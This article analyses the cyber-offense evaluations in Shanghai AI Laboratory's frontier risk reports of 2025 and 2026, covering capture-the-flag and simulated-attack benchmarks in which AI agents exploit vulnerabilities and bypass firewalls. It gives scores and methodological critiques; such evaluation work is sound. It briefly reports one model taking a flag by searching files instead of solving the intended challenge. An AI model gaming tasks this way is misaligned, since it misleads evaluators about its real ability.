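# Cyber-offense findings in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 frontier risk report

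## The report, its risk zones and the models it tested

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that it had tested 18 language models for cyber offense, the use of AI to attack computer systems, and that none had crossed its early-warning "yellow line". The best solved a quarter of the hacking-competition problems and earned about 42 percent of the points in a series of simulated attacks, but none completed a multi-stage attack.

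Shanghai AI Laboratory is a Chinese research institute that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as state-backed. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists it among the drafters of a document on generative AI safety. The cyber findings come from the lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report published on 22 July 2025 and revised on 26 July. The report covers seven kinds of severe risk, including cyber offense.

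The report applies the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework v1.0, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. They released the framework to coincide with the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 26 to 28 July 2025. AI Frontiers also credits both organizations with the test results, but the report's acknowledgments thank Concordia AI for its partnership on the framework and for running the biological and chemical tests. A few Concordia AI staff are among the report's authors, though the cyber experiments appear to have been the laboratory's own work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026 as version 1.5, assessed five areas, again including cyber offense.

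### Zones and lines

The framework sorts models into three zones according to what a developer should do with them. A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely as long as someone keeps monitoring it. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should strengthen mitigations and control the deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

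The yellow line separates the green zone from the yellow zone, and the red line separates yellow from red. Shanghai AI Lab defines a red line as an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line as an early-warning indicator tied to a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. A model can therefore cross a yellow line even if nobody has been harmed or has tried to cause harm.

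For cyber offense, the red line is the point at which an AI system gains "the capacity to inflict real-world destruction through cyber attacks". A model crosses the yellow line when its ability to help an attacker, or to attack on its own, is high enough that the developer should put mitigations in place before deployment. The laboratory proposes a numerical threshold for this level in each of its two cyber experiments.

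The report proposes no number for the red line, on the grounds that existing benchmarks are neither comprehensive nor realistic enough to evaluate it. It recommends further testing in simulated environments that closely resemble critical infrastructure, with cybersecurity professionals, rather than automated scoring alone, making the final judgment. The laboratory's statement that no model crossed a red line is therefore, for cyber-offense, an inference from the yellow line rather than the result of a direct test. A model that has not crossed the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, has presumably not crossed the red line either. That seems reasonable, but it depends on the yellow line being set in the right place.

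The scheme is based on the "AI-45° Law", which Bowen Zhou, the report's scientific director, and three colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this principle, safety should advance in step with capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

The report also covers six other risks. The laboratory found no model over the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research and development. For both self-replication and strategic deception, it placed most models in the green zone and some reasoning models in the yellow. It placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. It set no threshold for collusion between agents.

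### Environment, threat source and capability

The framework turns a general worry into a threat scenario by specifying the conditions under which someone would deploy the model (the deployment environment), where the danger comes from (the threat source) and what the model must be able to do (the enabling capability). The laboratory calls this E-T-C analysis. A threat needs a particular combination of all three. For example, a model with strong hacking skills poses a different risk when a security firm uses it than when a criminal group does.

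The laboratory also uses the threat source to group risks into families. Its project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four: misuse by malicious outsiders, loss of control over the model, accidents caused by human error or a model's misjudgment, and systemic risks from a poor fit between the technology and social institutions. Cyber offense counts as misuse. The 2025 tests covered every family except accidents.

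Shanghai AI Lab applies the scheme to cyber offense by specifying environments, threat sources and capabilities. The environments include anonymous criminal infrastructure on hosting services that tolerate abuse, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under central command), and a clandestine state operation with its own store of undisclosed vulnerabilities. The threat sources range from attackers who want to automate their work and reach more victims at lower cost, to highly skilled intruders who go after well-defended targets, to state-sponsored groups that run long campaigns against several strategic targets at once. The capabilities are specialist knowledge of security and IT operations, and general skills such as reasoning, coding and using tools.

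In both experiments, the agents work against practice targets, mostly inside isolated software containers. Neither experiment recreates a botnet or a state operation. The laboratory measures capability and uses the environments and threat sources to explain why that capability would matter. This is reasonable, since nobody should build a criminal botnet to test a language model, but it means that the step from a score to a real-world risk depends more on argument than on measurement.

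### Two ways a model could help an attack

The laboratory divides cyber-offense risk into uplift risk and autonomy risk, citing Google's safety documents for the distinction. Uplift risk is the risk that a model makes human attackers more capable or efficient. They still run the attack but need less skill or time, and people who could not have attacked before may now be able to. Autonomy risk is the risk that a model carries out the attack itself, from reconnaissance (the search for targets and weak points) to the final objective. The worry is scale and speed, since one person could launch many such attacks at once.

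Both experiments test the models as agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, runs a tool such as a command line, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes or reaches a step limit.

The laboratory tested uplift risk with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the player has to find a hidden string, the flag. The challenges came from CyBench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. For autonomy risk, the laboratory built PACEbench, its own benchmark of simulated attacks. Most PACEbench scenarios use a CVE, an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalog of known software flaws. Two scenarios also put the target behind a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects traffic to a website and blocks suspected attacks.

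The CTF challenges measure uplift risk only indirectly. The laboratory has in mind a "semi-knowledgeable" attacker working with an agent, but in the experiment the agent works alone. The argument for using the challenges is that they require the separate skills that make up a real attack, in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished code), so a model with those skills can help a user who lacks them. But uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with the model and without it, and a solo test doesn't measure that difference. A model might fail a challenge on its own but still save a person a day's work, or it might solve one that the person could have solved unaided. The laboratory acknowledges in its general limitations that it relies on benchmark performance as a stand-in where comprehensive studies with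 human participants are missing.

In both experiments, the laboratory calculates a safety score by subtracting the benchmark score, as a fraction, from one. A model that solves 25 percent of the challenges has a safety score of 0.75. A more capable attacker scores lower, and a model crosses the yellow line when its safety score falls below a set value.

"Safety" is a slightly odd name for this score, which on its own does not distinguish refusal from inability. A model that refused every request to attack would get a perfect 1.0, and so would a model too weak to attack anything. The two cases call for different responses from a developer, because a clever user may talk a model out of a refusal but can't so easily talk it into a skill it lacks.

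### The models

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers, all available before its evaluation period ended on 10 July 2025. It chose models that varied in size, openness, generation within a model family, and use of extended reasoning, which means working through a problem step by step before answering. It tested three of them, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 21 configurations.

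| Developer | Models | Access | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B), QwQ-32B, Qwen-3 (8B, 32B) | Open | Qwen-2.5 without; QwQ with; Qwen-3 both ways |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 | Proprietary | Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways; Claude Sonnet 4 without |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | V3 without; R1 with |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | Proprietary | Hybrid model, one configuration |
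| Meta | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B), Llama 3.3 (70B) | Open | Without |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | Open | Without |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o4-mini | Proprietary | GPT-4o without; o4-mini with |

The figures with a B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The laboratory says the models it tested range from 7 to 405 billion parameters, but its own table lists the two DeepSeek models at 685 billion each. Thirteen of the models are open, so anyone can download and run them. The laboratory accessed the five proprietary models through their developers' official interfaces.

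It also gave each model a capability score, so that it could plot capability against safety. Half of the score comes from general tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and work as an agent. For cyber offense the other half comes from four tests of security and IT knowledge. Before averaging, the laboratory rescales every test so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1:

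rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

A capability score of 0.8 therefore shows how a model compares with the others in the set, and adding a stronger model could lower every other model's score. The safety score does not depend on which other models are included.

This range of models is useful for studying how risk changes with size or reasoning, but less useful for supporting the claim that frontier models are in the green zone. Three of the 18 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their weak hacking results are poor evidence about the most capable systems of mid-2025. Only a handful of the models, mainly the proprietary ones and DeepSeek-R1, are relevant to that claim.

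The laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4, o4-mini but not o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each case, the omitted model was the more powerful of the two and had already been released. The laboratory certainly knew of at least Opus 4 and o3, because it cites their system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's testing and safety. One card covers Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and the other covers o3 and o4-mini. The laboratory says it consulted both on 19 June 2025, three weeks before the cut-off. Its selection principles don't explain the omissions. Cost might explain them, but that is a guess.

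A similar but smaller problem is that the laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 only without extended reasoning, even though it concludes that reasoning increases a model's cyber risk.

It is hard to say how much the missing models matter. In the CTF experiment, more capable models tended to have lower safety scores, so Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have scored closer to the yellow line than the tested models from the same families, or possibly beyond it. The pattern was less regular in the simulated attacks, where the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude Sonnet 4. The laboratory is more careful in the cyber chapter than in its summary, and writes in the chapter that it cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines.

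## The capture-the-flag experiment

To estimate uplift risk, Shanghai AI Laboratory ran all 21 model configurations on the 40 CyBench challenges. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the challenges in *Cybench* from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover six domains: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics (recovering hidden information from files or recorded traffic), exploitation (making a faulty program do what an attacker wants) and a miscellaneous group. Each challenge comes with a short description and some starter files, and many also have a server to attack. Scoring is automatic because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every challenge to make sure it could be solved.

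### How a run worked

The agent worked inside an isolated container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. It had a command line, a Python interpreter and unrestricted internet access, and it could install more software. The run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, made a third wrong submission or reached the 30th message.

The laboratory describes the message limit in the CTF experiment as 30 turns in one place and 15 rounds in another. These agree if each round is one message from the model and one reply from the computer. A model therefore had about 15 actions to understand a challenge, find the flaw and exploit it, and it got one run per challenge. The laboratory allowed 75 messages in its general tests of agent ability, and 150 steps and up to five attempts in the simulated attacks.

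The laboratory also kept the task descriptions short. Its "hard" prompt lists the agent's files and the server's location, and little else. An "easy" version adds a hint about the obstacle and how the agent might get past it. The laboratory preferred the hard prompt because it thought that version tested risk more accurately.

### The scores

DeepSeek-R1-0528 did best, with a quarter of the challenges.

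| Challenges solved, out of 40 | Score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| 9 | 22.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| 8 | 20% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 7 | 17.5% | GPT-4o, Qwen-3-32B (with reasoning) |
| 4 | 10% | DeepSeek-V3-0324, QwQ-32B |
| 3 | 7.5% | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5-72B |
| 2 | 5% | Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen-3-8B (with reasoning), Qwen-3-32B (without reasoning) |
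| 1 | 2.5% | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen-2.5-32B |
| 0 | 0% | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-8B (without reasoning) |

Altogether the models succeeded in 90 of 840 runs, or about 11 percent. The order at the top of the table means little, because first, second and third place are each only one challenge apart. If the 40 challenges are a sample from a larger set of similar problems, a score of 10 out of 40 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 40 percent for the true success rate.

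The same models did far better on written tests of security and IT knowledge, which are mostly multiple choice. On CyberMetric, which has 10,000 cybersecurity questions, they scored between 74.5 and 94.6 percent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83 percent but didn't capture a single flag. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical scores on both CyberMetric and a second knowledge test, SecEval, but Gemini solved eight challenges and Llama solved one. Scores on these tests are evidently a poor guide to whether a model can work toward an answer through a series of commands.

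More capable models generally captured more flags. The safety score is only the CyBench score inverted, so the graph compares one measure of ability with another. The laboratory therefore reads too much into the result when it describes an "inherent trade-off" between capability and safety.

The laboratory also argues that models pose a measurable CTF risk only above a critical level of general capability, since those with capability scores under 0.4 solved almost nothing. This could be a floor effect, because CyBench has no beginner challenges and a model that can do the easiest parts of an attack but never reaches a flag scores zero, just like a model that can do none of it.

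### The 11-minute mark

First solve time is the time between a challenge's release and the first correct submission by a human team. In CyBench, it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. It has the advantage of measuring difficulty from real competitors' results rather than an organizer's guess, but it depends on who entered, and Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing times directly across competitions.

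Most of the challenges that any model solved in 2025 had first solve times under 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues had found the same boundary the year before, when none of their eight models, working without guidance, solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. The laboratory interprets this boundary as a performance ceiling. But both experiments stopped the agents after 15 rounds, and a problem that takes expert teams hours may well need more than 15 commands. This shared limit could partly explain why the two results agree.

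The limit probably doesn't fully explain the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues guided the models toward the right technique on CyBench's hardest challenge, but none could carry it out. Later models have passed the ceiling. According to *Cybench*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in a subset of 35.

There were two exceptions in the 2025 runs. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini both solved a challenge with a first solve time of 42 minutes, and Qwen-3-32B solved one at 132 minutes. The laboratory suggests that frontier models such as o4-mini may be starting to break through the barrier. The 42-minute result fits that reading, but the leading models missed the 132-minute challenge, which was solved by a much smaller model that solved only seven challenges in total. Each model had only one run, so this could be due to luck, or the human teams could have been unusually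 slow.

Published solutions could also explain some of the 90 successes. The competition organizers had released detailed write-ups of their challenges, the agents could search the internet, and the newest models came out well after the competitions ended. A model might therefore have found a solution online or been trained on it. The laboratory's cyber chapter describes no check for either, so some of the successes may overstate the models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

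### Submissions and failed runs

Of the 90 successes, 83 came on the first submission. The laboratory concludes that models either get a challenge right at once or fail to correct themselves. This inference is weak because the submission count doesn't capture self-correction before submitting, when the agent may have tried several commands, read the errors and changed course. Flags also tend to have a recognizable format, so an agent that has found one usually has little reason to doubt it.

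The conclusion depends on how often models recovered after a wrong first submission. They did so in seven runs, but the laboratory doesn't state how many other runs had a wrong first submission, so the rate is unknown. There is some evidence elsewhere that models of this period persisted with failed approaches. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published a week before the laboratory's report, singles out Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory didn't test, for a marked improvement in adapting its approach instead of repeating what hadn't worked.

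In failed runs, some models, notably Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, tended to use up their three submissions on wrong flags, while others ran out of rounds. The laboratory associates running out of rounds with weaker models, but it also reports this for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on challenges "beyond their capabilities". Reaching the round limit doesn't prove that they were. R1 might not have known how to proceed, or it might have been a few commands from the flag, and only a longer run could show which.

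### The effect of reasoning

The laboratory tested three models with and without extended reasoning, and all three solved more challenges with it. Qwen-3-8B went from zero to two, Qwen-3-32B from two to seven, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from eight to nine. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on a Qwen-2.5 base, solved four challenges, compared with one for the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32B.

Qwen-3-8B is a useful case because its knowledge didn't improve along with its hacking. Its scores fell slightly on three of the four knowledge tests when it reasoned, which supports the laboratory's view that reasoning helps a model apply what it already has. The numbers are small, though. Suppose Qwen-3-32B's seven successes include both of the challenges that it solved without reasoning. Then reasoning changed five outcomes, all for the better, and if it really made no difference, five changes would all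 go the same way about one time in 16:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

One model's result isn't strong evidence on its own, but the effect is more believable because every pair moved in the same direction. Its size remains uncertain, and for Claude the difference was a single challenge.

The conclusions of the laboratory's cyber chapter misreport this evidence. They cite success rates of 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 as proof that reasoning models do better. The results table lists R1 at 25 percent and V3 at 10 percent, so the conclusions swap the two models and also misstate V3's score. They also cite Gemini 2.5 as a model that gained from reasoning, although the laboratory tested it in only one configuration, and state that Qwen-2.5-32B solved no challenges, although the table lists one. The table is more reliable because its entries add up to the 90 successes that the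 laboratory reports elsewhere. None of these errors affects the green-zone result.

### The same models in other hands

If the setup held the models back, other testers should have got better results from them. The most telling comparison is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic reported in the model's system card had solved 15 of 34 CyBench challenges (44 percent) at least once. In the laboratory's single runs, the model solved 9 of 40 (22.5 percent).

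Three differences make the gap hard to interpret. Anthropic left out six challenges. Claude's score on the full set would be 37.5 percent if it failed all six and 52.5 percent if it solved them all, a range that includes the 40 percent corresponding to the laboratory's yellow line. Anthropic also gave the model repeated trials and counted a challenge as solved if any trial succeeded, which raises a score even when the model is no better on a typical run. Its agent was also better equipped, with prompts that encouraged the model to reflect on its work and a tool for managing several command-line sessions at once. It is impossible to tell from the published totals how much each difference contributed.

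The repeated trials seem more relevant than a single run for estimating risk, because an attacker who fails once can usually try again with little effort, unless the failed attempt alerts the defender. A single run gives a fair estimate of a model's reliability but underestimates what a patient user could get from it.

Zhang and colleagues provide a closer comparison for Llama 3.1 405B, which they also tested on all 40 challenges with one attempt and 15 rounds. It solved three challenges in their test and one in the laboratory's. Their GPT-4o, probably an earlier version, solved five with one attempt and seven with the best of three, while the laboratory's GPT-4o solved seven with one attempt. The laboratory's agent therefore wasn't consistently worse than theirs, and differences of two challenges could be due to chance.

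More attempts don't guarantee a high score either. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a coding model that had ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges and solved 25 percent of them. R1 got the same score with only one attempt per challenge, so the two results don't represent the same ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory lists insufficient elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do, among the general limitations of its report. The headline result doesn't reflect that limitation enough, at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

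### What solo runs miss about human help

In the laboratory's threat scenario, a person works alongside the agent and could give it hints, notice when it is stuck or take over a step. The hard prompt removes even the hints, which makes the experiment less like that scenario than it had to be.

In a different set of runs, Zhang and colleagues provided some of the help a human partner might give by breaking each challenge into a sequence of smaller questions leading to the flag. Given three attempts and an interactive terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27.5 percent of the challenges with this guidance and 20 percent without it. The hardest challenge it solved had a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes with guidance and 11 minutes without. But with a single attempt and a simpler interface, the same model did slightly worse with guidance than without. The guided runs also allowed up to five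 rounds for every question, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time.

The smaller questions also show useful work that a count of captured flags misses. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10 percent of the challenges on its own but answered 46.8 percent of the intermediate questions, such as which file contains a weakness. Those answers might be valuable to someone who could do the rest. Similarly, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* mentions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave high-level advice on how to approach a challenge without carrying out the steps. A test of the model working alone counts that as a failure, even though a human attacker might want exactly that kind of advice.

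A captured flag can also overstate a model's hacking ability. Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet finding a flag by searching the file system instead of exploiting a flaw in a program as intended. That shortcut earns full marks in a CTF but would be little help to someone breaking into a real server.

Anthropic measured uplift directly for biological weapons planning, where participants averaged 24 percent without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a separate group averaged 50 percent with it. For cyber offense, its system card lists only tasks that the model attempted itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory bases its whole uplift finding on the CyBench results, which Anthropic didn't treat as "load-bearing" for its own assessment of the threat.

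## The simulated-attack experiment and its 2026 repeat

Shanghai AI Laboratory built PACEbench, its test of autonomy risk, to cover whole attacks. It argued that most tests of AI hacking cover separate stages of an attack and leave out the defenses, so they measure "toy attacks". A CTF player knows that the challenge contains a flaw, whereas a real attacker often doesn't know which machines are vulnerable, may have to break into several in turn, and may run into defenses.

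### The 15 scenarios

Nine of the 15 scenarios consist of a single CVE on a single target. The flaws include SQL injection (a way of slipping commands into a website's database queries), uploads of files that a site should reject, and remote execution of an attacker's code. The targets were live practice machines on iChunqiu, an online training platform, where 28 to 86 percent of human users had solved them. The laboratory gave the agents each CVE with two prompts, one containing a general description of the flaw and the other a detailed write-up of the solution.

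Three scenarios are networks with several hosts. One has a single vulnerable host and two harmless, fully updated services. Another has four vulnerable hosts and the same two services. The last, a control, has only the four vulnerable hosts.

The full attack chain links three vulnerabilities across two connected networks. The agent has to break into the outer network and use that access to reach the inner one.

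In the two remaining scenarios, a web application firewall (WAF) stood between the agent and a vulnerable website. One WAF was deliberately misconfigured. The other was properly configured with an up-to-date version of the ModSecurity Core Rule Set, a widely used set of filtering rules. In both scenarios, the agent received only the target's network address.

The laboratory modeled its agent on CAI, an existing framework for AI security testing. The agent could use a command line, write and run code, and operate a professional tool for testing websites. Its instructions were always to propose a next step, even when stuck, and never to fake a result. It had five attempts per task, each with up to 150 steps, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

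As in Anthropic's CyBench test, the repeated attempts raise the scores. If a model has a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of passing within five is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67

So a pass shows that a model can do something, but not that it does it reliably.

### How the points add up

The laboratory weighted the four task groups at 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent. The points below assume that tasks within a group count equally, which fits every published score.

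| Group | Tasks | Share of score | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single CVEs | 9 | 30% | 3.33 |
| Multi-host networks | 3 | 20% | 6.67 |
| Full attack chain | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| WAF-protected targets | 2 | 30% | 15 |

A model gets no points for finishing part of a task. A model that exploited every CVE and cleared every multi-host network would score 50, which is the laboratory's yellow line.

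Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.7. According to the laboratory, it got past the misconfigured WAF and succeeded in the network with one vulnerable host, but no model passed the other two networks, the chain or the stronger WAF. That leaves 20 points, or six single CVEs:

6 × 3.33 + 6.67 + 15 ≈ 41.7

The same arithmetic shows which other models passed the misconfigured WAF. Only WAF tasks aren't worth a multiple of 3.33 points, so a score that isn't a multiple of 3.33 must include points from one. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have such scores.

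| Model | Score | Score without the misconfigured WAF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without reasoning) | 41.7 | 26.7 |
| o4-mini | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-3-32B (with reasoning) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| The other 11 configurations | 0 | 0 |

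Claude 3.7 Sonnet's whole lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from one task, getting past a badly configured firewall. Bypassing a defense arguably deserves a high weight, but this task counts as much as four and a half CVEs, so the order of the top models depends heavily on it.

The single-CVE points are also hard to interpret because the scoring formula counts each CVE once, and the laboratory doesn't explain how it combined the results from the two prompts. If a success with the detailed write-up counts, Claude may have exploited some of its six CVEs only by following someone else's solution, which is weaker evidence of autonomy.

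### Open and proprietary models

All five proprietary models scored higher than every open model. DeepSeek-R1, which came first in the CTF experiment, scored only 13.3 in the simulated attacks. The laboratory concludes that success in autonomous attacks depends more on specialized skills and strategic reasoning than on general capability.

Limited context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a more mundane explanation for at least part of the gap. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four proprietary and three open models on a larger version of the benchmark, and found that the open ones, from DeepSeek and Qwen, often ran out of context. They list limits of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the DeepSeek models and 32,000 for Qwen-3-32B, compared with 128,000 to one million for the proprietary models. A long attack produces a lot of tool output, and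 an agent that can't hold it all will lose track of what it has found.

DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in that test. Its responses were erratic and extremely slow, and the researchers treated the score as an outlier. They suspected either problems at the company serving the model or safety training that made it resist the task. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also occasionally refused requests. A low score may therefore reflect a refusal or a technical limit. Neither would necessarily stop an attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware.

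### Where the agents failed

Among the single CVEs, models did best on SQL injection and on a flaw that exposed restricted files. Nearly all models failed on command injection (getting a server to run an attacker's commands) and path traversal (reaching files outside a website's public folder). The detailed write-up usually helped, but some models succeeded with the short prompt after failing with the long one. The laboratory suggests that human solutions can limit what a model explores. The difference could also be luck, since the settings were chosen to add some randomness between attempts.

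The laboratory's main conclusion about the multi-host networks is that harmless hosts distracted the agents. Many agents scanned the network inefficiently, couldn't tell vulnerable services from secure ones, or got stuck investigating a service with nothing to find. This is a plausible description of the runs, but the pass rates don't establish it. No model passed the control network, which has no harmless hosts, and some models passed the network with two harmless hosts and one vulnerable one.

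The larger networks were also a poor test of distraction because both included the command-injection flaw that nearly every model had failed to exploit on its own. If passing meant compromising all four vulnerable hosts, most models would have failed with or without distractions. A better test would use one flaw that the models can exploit and compare each model's success on it alone and then among a growing number of harmless hosts.

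Liu, Huang and colleagues repeat the claim that harmless hosts make an attack harder, but their example doesn't fit it. Several models exploited a file-upload flaw in isolation but failed when the target was part of a network. According to the paper's main text, harmless hosts surrounded the target, but the appendix lists three vulnerable services in that network and no harmless ones. The example suggests instead that multiple targets make an attack harder.

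The attack chain gives clearer evidence of a limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-32B completed its initial stages, such as gaining access to the first host, but none reached the inner network. They failed to use information from the first break-in or lost track of the overall objective. The chain was scored all or nothing, so these three models got zero, the same as models that never broke in. With only one chain, the result can't show whether the agents struggled with long attacks in general or with something particular to this one.

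### Whether reasoning increased the risk

The laboratory writes that models with reasoning "consistently pose a higher risk" in automated attacks than models without it, but its scores show several exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 with and without reasoning, and Qwen-3-8B scored zero in both modes. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored zero, as did the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32B. GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, outscored DeepSeek-R1, which does.

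Reasoning helped in some cases. Qwen-3-32B went from zero to 10 points with it, and DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3. No model did worse with reasoning than its closest counterpart without it. The pairs that tied at zero are weak evidence, since a model could improve considerably and still not pass any task. Claude's tie is stronger evidence that reasoning made no difference, although equal totals don't prove that it passed the same tasks in both modes. Overall, the results are consistent with a modest benefit for some models, but the CTF experiment is better evidence that reasoning has an effect.

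### The larger benchmark

Liu, Huang and colleagues published *PACEbench* in October 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The new version of the benchmark has 32 environments: 17 single CVEs, seven multi-host networks, five attack chains and three targets behind WAFs. All three WAFs are current, production-grade products, so the misconfigured one that three models had passed in July is gone. Networks and chains now carry 30 percent of the weight each, and single CVEs and WAF targets 20 percent each, which shifts the emphasis toward networks and chains.

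The researchers also built a new agent, PACEagent, which divides an attack into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation and keeps a summary of its work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again scored highest, with 0.241 on a scale from zero to one. No model passed any of the WAF tasks. With the same model, PACEagent scored 65 percent higher overall than CAI and used about 28 percent more tokens.

The researchers chose models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini because the flagship models were too expensive, and argued that the difference in cybersecurity performance was often marginal. This makes cost a more likely explanation for the similar gaps in the July selection. The researchers also dropped Claude Sonnet 4 after preliminary runs because it was more expensive and less successful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agrees with the July result.

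The paper gives GPT-5-mini a total of 0.185, which is wrong because its category scores add up to 0.244, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total. Papernotes' *PACEbench*, an unofficial summary of the conference version, lists lower category scores for the model and a total of 0.154, so the authors probably corrected the error. The summary also lists the full GPT-5 at 0.181, still behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

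### Version 1.5

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues used the 32 environments and the new weights in version 1.5 of the laboratory's risk report. None of the models they tested had been in the July 2025 set. The table gives each model's four group scores and weighted total.

| Model | Single CVEs | Networks | Chains | WAFs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
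| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
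| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The best score fell from 0.417 in July 2025 to 0.335, but the two aren't directly comparable because the tasks and weights had changed and the easiest WAF was no longer included. The scoring method also appears to differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe each task as a pass or a fail, which would make every network score a multiple of one-seventh and every chain score a multiple of one-fifth, but the published scores don't fit those fractions. They do match fractions of the 19 vulnerabilities in the seven networks and the 15 in the five chains, so the researchers probably gave partial credit for each vulnerability exploited. Papernotes describes a partial-credit rule of this kind in the conference paper.

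It is fairer to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.335 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the larger benchmark. Version 1.5 reports using the CAI agent, and the October figures imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between about 0.13 and 0.15 with that agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score would then be more than double. It is also higher than the 0.241 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored with the stronger PACEagent. The two teams may have configured CAI differently, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the evidence points to rising capability.

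The chain scores also confirm that no model completed an attack chain, because each of the five chains contains three vulnerabilities and the best models exploited two of the 15.

Liu, Yu and colleagues write that no model succeeded in any WAF task, but their table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 one success in three. The totals include these successes. Without them, Claude would score about 0.268, GPT-5.2 0.213 and MiniMax 0.086, and the ranking would stay the same.

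This problem matters because Liu, Huang and colleagues had written in October that passing any one of these WAF tasks would mark "a critical leap in capability". If the table is right, three models had made that leap by early 2026, and anyone can download one of them, MiniMax-M2.1.

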